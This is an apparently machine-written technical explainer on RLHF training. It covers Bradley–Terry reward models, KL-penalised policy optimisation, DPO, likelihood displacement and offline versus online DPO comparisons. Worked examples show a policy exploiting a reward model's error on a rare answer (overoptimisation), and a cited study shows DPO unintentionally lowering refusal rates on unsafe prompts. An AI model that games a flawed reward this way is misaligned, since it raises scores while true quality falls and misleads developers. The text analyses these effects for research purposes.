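# Reward models as classifiers and policies as generators: how each learns from preferences and how they affect each other in training

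## Two training problems built on the same preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, and their choices become training data. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like but most people can tell which of two is better, such as summarising a long post or declining a request politely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

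Preference training usually involves two models, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the language model that writes the answers and that developers want to improve. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule for choosing an action in a situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. The policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and it writes an answer by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how well people would like the answer.

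The human judgements come as preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the answer a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record why. The reason may have been the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and only a large number of other pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

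*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. Next, they sample two answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask people to choose between them, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they train the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model also serves as the reference policy, which the trained policy should stay close to.

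### Predicting a choice

To learn from pairs, the reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

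loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer does, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Training a reward model on preference pairs is ordinary supervised classification. The input is a prompt with two answers, the label is one of two classes (left or right), and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) calls the formula a binary classification loss. Liu and colleagues make the connection more exact. Developers commonly build a reward model by replacing the layer of a pretrained language model that predicts the next token with a layer that has a single output. The new layer takes a weighted sum of the features that the network computes from the text (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). If the features stay fixed,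 fitting the weights is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice, developers train the whole network with the same loss.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to that prompt. The formula also makes the strong assumption that one score per answer can account for every rater's choices, even though raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

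Training the reward model is relatively easy because the pairs are collected beforehand, and the model's mistakes don't change the pairs it trains on later. Developers can set some pairs aside and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. This held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of performance on further pairs *of the same kind*. Even a perfect reward model will normally score below 100%, because people do not always agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers differ by 1 in true reward, people choose the lower-reward answer 27% of the time.

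### Producing an answer

The policy's task has a different form. It should earn a high reward on average over its own answers without moving too far from the reference policy:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's probability of the same answer. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to increase reward.

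In each training step, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the answers. The training program then subtracts the KL penalty from each score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives the resulting reward for an answer y as r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)), where π is the policy's probability and π_ref is the reference policy's. The program compares this reward with a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. The baseline can come from a separate network trained to predict it or from averaging the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The update raises the probability of answers that beat their baseline and lowers the probability of those that fell short. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF, also limits how much the policy can change in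 one update. The updated policy then samples new answers.

The policy generates its own training data because training maximises the average reward over the answers it currently gives. Old answers cannot supply that average once the policy has changed. The reward model only scores how good an answer looks and doesn't provide a corrected one to imitate, so the policy has to sample a better answer before an update can reinforce it.

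Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data. Answers from any other source, including an earlier version of the same policy, are off-policy. The preference pairs in the three-step procedure are on-policy only while the policy is identical to the model that generated them, so they become off-policy after the first update. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues class this method as off-policy because the policy never generates the answers it learns from.

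| | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Stored preference pairs, the same throughout training | The policy's own answers, new at every step |
| Training objective | Minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) | Maximise average reward minus β times the KL divergence |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out pairs | How good people find the new answers, for which the reward is a stand-in |
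| Effect of an error | Costs something on the pairs where it occurs, so an error on rare answers costs little | An overrated answer becomes more probable, appears in more samples and earns further updates in its favour |

The terms "classifier" and "generator" describe what the reward model and the policy each have to learn. The policy is called generative here because training changes its distribution over whole texts. Both usually start as the same pretrained language model, so the terms don't imply different kinds of model. Some reward models also generate text, writing a verdict or the reasons for it before they score an answer.

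### Four answers and one bad score

The exact solution to the policy's objective illustrates the last row of the table. For a given reward model and a given β, the ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on the relative probabilities of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which follows a systematic bias in people's labels through the whole pipeline, states that if the bias shifts the reward difference between two answers by Δr, the ideal policy's odds between them change by a factor of exp(Δr/β). Real training stops short of the ideal policy by an amount that depends on the size of the model and the optimisation method.

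Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A, B and C are ordinary, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.333. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores all three correctly. D is a rare answer, with a probability of 0.001. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model scores it 5 because the training pairs rarely contained D and so did not correct the error.

With β = 0.5, the multiplier exp(reward/β) is e^10, or about 22,000, for D and e^4, or about 55, for A. The products are 22.0 for D, 18.2 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.3 for C. They add up to 43.0, so D makes up 22.0/43.0, or 51%, of the policy's answers. The same arithmetic with β = 1 gives the rest of the table.

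| β | Share of A | Share of D | KL divergence (nats) | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 64.0% | 3.9% | 0.36 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 3.17 | 3.46 | 0.39 |

Moderate optimisation improves the policy. At β = 1 it has moved mostly towards A, the best answer, and people would be happier with its answers than with the reference policy's. With further optimisation, the predicted reward doubles while the true reward falls well below its starting value. If the reward model had scored D correctly, the true reward would have kept rising, from 1.57 at β = 1 to 1.85 at β = 0.5. Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls, and they have measured it in real language models.

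The KL penalty allows this because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. D has become 512 times more probable than under the reference policy, but the natural logarithm of 512 is only 6.2. At β = 0.5, the penalty on D is 3.1 points. The reward model gives D 5 points, so D is left with about 1.9, exactly as much as A after its own small penalty.

Testing the reward model beforehand on answers from the reference policy would not have revealed the error. Only about 3 in 1,000 pairs of different answers drawn from that policy include D. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a reward model with every score right would agree with 78.1% of their choices, and the faulty one would agree with 77.9%. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, chance alone moves the result by more than a percentage point in either direction, which would hide this difference. If the developer instead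 drew the test pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.5, about 90% of them would contain D, and the reward model would put the wrong answer first in every one of those.

In practice, the rare item D is a feature that many answers can share rather than a single string of text, because a policy rarely samples the same long answer twice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, says that an optimised policy may force the reward model to extrapolate to styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were uncommon in the comparison data.

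### When the answers move away from the data

The two tests in the example used the same reward model to score different sets of answers. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In RLHF, the policy's own improvement causes this shift.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved a limit on the damage. The gap between the policy's predicted and true average reward can be no larger than the product of two numbers. One is the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the kind of data it trained on. The other is an amplification factor, which equals 1 when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the training answers and grows as the policy favours answers that were rare there. To get it, divide the policy's probability of each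 answer by the training probability, square the ratios, average them over the training distribution and take the square root. (The proof puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling affects both sides alike.)

In the four-answer case, the typical error on the training distribution is 0.19, which looks harmless. The amplification factor is 1.7 at β = 1 and 16.2 at β = 0.5. The bound at β = 0.5 is therefore about 3.08, almost equal to the actual gap of 3.07 (3.46 minus 0.39). The bound is seldom this tight. At β = 1 it is 0.32 and the actual gap is 0.23, and the gap could be close to zero for a reward model whose errors are on answers the policy never produces. The theorem limits how large the gap can be, but a developer cannot simply calculate that limit, because the typical error is measured against true rewards that nobody observes directly.

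More preference pairs of the same kind would not necessarily help. Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model that is too simple to reproduce human preferences everywhere, as any real one presumably is. Training makes such a model most accurate where the data are dense. With unlimited pairs from the starting policy, it reaches the best fit for that policy's answers, which generally differs from the best fit for later answers. They illustrate this with a toy task in which an action is a point in a square and the reward surface has many bumps. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, ranks points from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on the policy's samples drops quickly once the policy starts training. The true reward improves at first and then gets worse.

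Ackermann and colleagues keep the old pairs and labels but retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In the toy task, three rounds of this bring the policy close to the optimum. Because the judge supplied no new information, this is good evidence that the mismatch caused the problem. The language-model results are harder to interpret because the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each round. On a summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia, standard PPO beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a larger reward model used in place of human judges, and three rounds of the corrected method reached 73.6%. In a separate set of single runs, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so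 about two thirds of the gain came without retraining the reward model. The weights were also nearly uniform in the language experiments, because the researchers flattened them heavily to keep the estimates stable.

Held-out accuracy is still useful, but it measures less than developers would like. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concluded that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Some researchers now report accuracy separately for different sources of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), for example, gives one figure for answers sampled from the initial policy and another for answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even the on-policy figure covers only answers the policy gives before training, and those answers shift as training proceeds.

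A reward model can stay reliable as the policy it trains changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, using a language model judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. It then checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during a run against an answer key that the judge could not access. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The policy changed and its answers grew longer, but it did not start producing a kind of answer that the judge scored too highly. However, these questions had right answers, and 100 steps is a short run. Where quality is a matter of preference, there is no answer key, so checking the reward model on the policy's latest answers requires new labels from people.

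## Direct preference optimisation: training the policy as if it were the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference pairs with the loss used to train reward models, so there is no separate reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method. Its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the algebraic fact that the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's probability acts as a score for that answer. This score can be trained on preference pairs in the same way as a reward model's score.

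### From the ideal policy to the loss

The derivation starts from the ideal policy of ordinary RLHF. For a given reward r, its formula is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the rescaling factor Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt. In the earlier example with four answers, Z was 43.0 at β = 0.5. For a real prompt nobody can compute it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens.

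DPO uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The second term depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. In the four-answer example, optimisation raised A's probability from 33.3% to 42.3%, so A's first term is 0.5 × log(1.27) = 0.12. D became 512 times more probable, so its first term is 3.12. Adding the second term, β log Z = 1.88, gives 2 for A and 5 for D, the scores the reward model had assigned.

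The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and β log Z cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. D's lead over A is 3.12 − 0.12 = 3, with no need to know Z. The last step is to replace the ideal policy with the policy in training, π, and to put the difference into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

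Everything in this formula is easy to compute without sampling an answer. The training program runs both stored answers through the policy and the frozen reference policy, adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens under each policy, and compares the totals.

The score β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward model, whereas an explicit reward model has a separate output layer for its score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the implicit form can represent any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. For each reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and this constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal policy. The theorem doesn't establish how well an implicit reward model ranks unfamiliar answers after training on a limited set of pairs, which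 has to be tested empirically.

### A classifier in training and a generator in use

During DPO training, the policy acts as a classifier. Given two answers, it predicts that people prefer the one with the higher log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and developers can measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. The training data stay fixed, as they do when training a reward model.

The policy can still generate answers because DPO compares quantities built from the policy's probabilities for whole answers, and the policy samples from those same probabilities after training. Unlike an explicit reward model's scores, these probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability that one answer loses goes to others. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two policies can therefore improve equally on the DPO loss while redistributing probability in very different ways.

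The gradient shows what a single update does. It raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, and it multiplies both pushes by

β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred).

The second factor is the probability that the implicit reward model currently gives to the wrong choice, so training concentrates on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both answers in every pair have the same implicit reward. An absurd rejected answer therefore gets the same initial weight as a plausible one.

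### The loss sets the gap between two answers

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each of two short answers a probability of 10%. After some training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. Log-ratios of −5 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected one would give the same margin and loss.

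| Log-ratios (preferred, rejected) | Loss | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | 0.693 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| +2, −3 | 0.474 | 73.9% | 0.5% | 25.6% |
| −5, −10 | 0.474 | 0.07% | 0.0005% | 99.9% |

The policy in the second row has learned to give the preferred answer. The one in the third row has almost stopped giving either answer and nearly always writes something that no rater compared. The loss and the weight on the next update are the same in both cases, so we can't tell the two policies apart from either. The difference would be harmless in an explicit reward model, because the level of its scores has no meaning, but in a policy the level determines how often people see the answer.

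With one fixed label per pair, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up after it reaches 0.5. The policy can widen the margin even while lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats it as a critical issue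 for direct methods. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test pairs as well as training pairs.

An argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) suggests that part of the fall is arithmetic. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO. If the reference policy matched the distribution of those answers perfectly, the average log-ratio over that distribution would be minus a KL divergence. That value is never positive, so any change to the policy would lower the average. A fall alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, which depends on where the probability goes.

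Razin and colleagues studied this in a deliberately simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings such as "yes" gained. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

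Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its internal representation of the text with a vector for that token. Imagine that the vectors contain one number, which measures how negative a word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". An update moves the representation in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected vector, which is 1 − 2 = −1. The scores then change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained on both. (Real training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps "No", and real vectors have thousands of dimensions.)

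In longer answers, training that lowers the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one, and the effect is stronger the more similarly the model represents the two. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity with a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They summed the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five levels of the score. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The edit distance between the two texts did not predict the effect.

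Their most worrying result concerns safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers from each model to each unsafe prompt, and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training mostly on pairs of refusals had moved probability from refusing to complying. Off-policy data cannot be the whole explanation, because the models generated the pairs themselves.

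When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity, the refusal rate no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the drop returned when they kept more. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. The experiments used small models and a narrow objective. Razin and colleagues note that direct methods have often improved general instruction following, so displacement there may usually be benign.

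Later work has focused on the push against rejected answers, which can lower the probability of many answers at once. Suppose that, at a position after the rejected answer has diverged from the preferred one, where only the downward push acts, the most probable token has a probability of 80%, a reasonable alternative 15%, the rejected token 0.1% and the remaining tokens 4.9%. Pushing down the rejected token's log-probability also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. After one exaggerated step (a step size of 1 on the scores), the most probable token has 88.7% and the alternative only 8.7%. The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so most of the top token's gain came from the other tokens. Researchers call this shift towards the most probable token the squeezing effect.

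*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to these downward updates. It proposes a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. Both this and the finding that similar pairs cause displacement can be true, because similar answers share the features that the downward push suppresses, while very unlikely answers have little probability of their own to lose.

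### What stored pairs leave undetermined

Displacement is possible because the DPO loss has no term for answers outside the pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single update, which raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the implicit reward model predicts. Answers that appear in no pair receive no preference signal. In a real network, their probabilities still change because all answers share parameters and their probabilities must sum to 1, but nobody has judged whether these changes are improvements.

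In two-stage training, an explicit reward model may score an unfamiliar answer badly wrong, as it did with D, but the answer at least gets a score when the policy writes it. The KL penalty also applies to whatever the policy writes. In DPO, β only scales the log-ratios of the stored answers, so the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has drifted elsewhere. (DPO isn't immune to overoptimisation either.)

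*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that if the data never include a particular bad answer, training never pushes its probability down, and that answer can keep probability that should go to the best one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that offline methods are limited to behaviour that the initial model and the preference data cover well. The source of the pairs therefore matters. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs came from the reference policy. When they used public datasets with answers from other models, they first fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

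### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the same loss but trains on new pairs instead of stored ones. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model as the annotator. At each step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, the annotator picks the better one, and a DPO update on that pair changes the policy before it writes the next two. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an argument that the division between offline and online algorithms is often misleading, because an offline algorithm with continuously refreshed data is effectively online.

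Sampling new pairs during training should limit the kind of displacement in the third row of the table. The policy in that row writes "other answers" 99.9% of the time, so nearly every new pair would consist of them, and the annotator could reject the bad ones. The refusal experiment doesn't contradict this, because Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs only once, before training. If the policy had started to comply with unsafe requests during online training, some of the new pairs would have paired a refusal with a harmful answer.

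The drawback of training on fresh samples is that it again requires a judge, which must be accurate on the policy's latest answers. The judge can be an explicit reward model, as in *D2PO* (2024). That study compared DPO on fixed pairs with the same loss on fresh samples labelled by the reward model, and found that sampling helped. The judge can also be a general language model following written instructions. If the judge has a systematic error, the policy can learn to exploit it, much as it can under PPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which fresh pairs to label, therefore used one model to label the training pairs and a different one to evaluate the result.

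Some methods use the policy's own implicit reward instead of an outside judge to label its new answers, as *SAIL* (2026) describes. This saves labelling, but the labels contain no new information about what people want, and an error in the implicit reward model can pass into the next round of training.

### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO is now often one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of modern post-training (the training that follows pretraining on general text). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using them in that order. No humans chose between the answers in its preference pairs. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3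 model. Both answers are off-policy. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

Further supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs helped. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9 and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7. The score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0. The Olmo team also found that stopping DPO early was important, which makes sense because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens.

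The same data can produce a worse model even when the loss converges. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO on pairs that the Olmo team had built in this way. Training converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than before DPO. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and the same recipe had caused no such problem in a model without experts. Switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts solved it. The pairs and the DPO formula were not at fault, and the developers could find the fault only by testing what the model generated.

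Other developers use a language model to build the pairs. For the Arabic-centred model in *Jais 2* (2026), a leading language model criticised the answers and supplied the preferred response. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that processing two answers together in DPO-style training roughly doubled the memory needed for a forward pass, so the developers cut the maximum length from 32,000 tokens to 16,000.

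Mistral AI used online DPO for the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026). The policy writes two answers, and a reward model compares them and estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses this probability in place of a hard label. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being better, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, whereas with a hard label it would keep falling as the margin grew. If an answer falls into an endless loop, Mistral AI automatically counts it as the loser. Stored pairs from other models might never contain this failure. Mistral AI reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO. For its reasoning models, it applies online DPO after reinforcement learning and removes the written reasoning before the reward model scores the answer.

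*Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained its 70-billion-parameter Swiss open model with offline and then online DPO, and its 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone. In the online stage, the policy generated 8 answers per prompt for the larger model and 12 for the smaller, a language model scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair. Preference training raised the average score on the developers' benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger model and from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller. Degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger model and from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller. The larger model's figures don't separate the effects of the two stages. The scoring model took up 8 of the 24 computing nodes in the smaller model's run and 16 of 144 in the larger one's.

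## A controlled comparison on summarisation: one step or two

Developers' training reports rarely show whether a separate reward model is worth having, because their offline and online runs differ in answers, judges and amount of training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, held as much of this constant as they could. They compared two methods of training a policy from the same human preference pairs. The one-step method is offline DPO. The two-step method trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the policy on new answers labelled by the reward model.

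Earlier comparisons had mostly favoured the two-step route. Swamy and colleagues cite 2024 studies led by Fahim Tajwar, Shusheng Xu, Yuda Song and Yunhao Tang. Some of these studies varied more than the source of the answers. Xu's group, for example, compared offline DPO with PPO, a different algorithm. The two-step route's advantage is puzzling because the second step adds no new human judgements.

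### Why the detour should not help

The data processing inequality makes the puzzle precise. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be what people prefer, Y the stored pairs together with the pretrained model, and Z the reward model and every label it produces. Z can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Sampling more answers from the policy doesn't help either, since nobody has judged them.

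Swamy and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, both routes end at the same policy. The main condition is that the two networks are equally expressive, meaning that the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies can represent implicitly. Offline DPO and reward model training then search the same set of functions with the same loss, so both find the function that best explains the pairs. The second step of the two-step route looks for the optimal policy for this function, which is the policy DPO had already found.

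Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each 50% of the time, and people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by log 3 ≈ 1.10. With β = 1, the ideal policy's odds are e^1.10 ≈ 3 to 1, so it produces A 75% of the time. DPO fits the gap between the two log-ratios to the same 1.10, so its policy also produces A 75% of the time.

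The theorem assumes exact optimisation, and the version with a reference policy also assumes that the policy network can represent the best unrestricted solution. The theorem holds for any number of pairs, whichever answers they cover. A shortage of data therefore can't make the two routes give different results unless one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

### The same pairs, two results

The task was to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. The training data included about 93,000 preference pairs from an earlier OpenAI project. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, had one extra linear layer, and was trained for one pass over the same pairs.

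Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings, so any gap between their results can't be due to a difference between DPO and PPO. For the two-step route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new preference pair. Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, but they sampled all the summaries in one batch before training, whereas Guo and colleagues sampled new ones at every step.

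GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
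| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both methods started from the fine-tuned model and trained for the same number of steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger. A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large in both models, but it could easily explain the difference between the last two figures for the larger model.

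In the smaller model's last row, the policy had already trained on the human pairs. Using a reward model trained on those same pairs raised its win rate by another 9.6 points, while a second pass of offline DPO with the same number of steps added only 2.5.

Online training might have raised the GPT-4o scores without improving the summaries. To check, Swamy and colleagues scored the policies without GPT-4o, using a measure that combines how well a policy fits the human preference pairs with how far it has moved from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy on this measure too, so offline DPO had not reached the best policy even by a standard close to its own objective.

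The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 2025 version of the paper also compared the routes on smaller fractions of the data and reported a steady gap of 10 to 12 points, which doesn't match the gap of about 6 in the main experiment. The version submitted to ICLR omits that test.

### Rival explanations

Tang's group had concluded that a policy learns more from its own answers than from answers it didn't write. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they add no new information, and that the ideal policy could in principle be computed from the reward model without any sampling. Both points are correct, but a learner can have all the information it needs without being able to use it. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules doesn't enable a player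 to find it. Sampling the policy's own answers also allows the reward model to score what the policy actually writes, which stored pairs can't do.

Song's group had argued that offline training can't keep the policy near the reference policy on answers missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that both routes in their experiment used the same regulariser. That argument is weaker, because the regulariser acts only on the answers in the training pairs and can keep a policy near the reference more effectively when the policy generated those answers.

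Another possible explanation is that extra samples, even redundant ones, make a solution easier to compute, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier although the original clues already fix the answer. If so, more samples should help further. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online DPO. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger, both within the noise.

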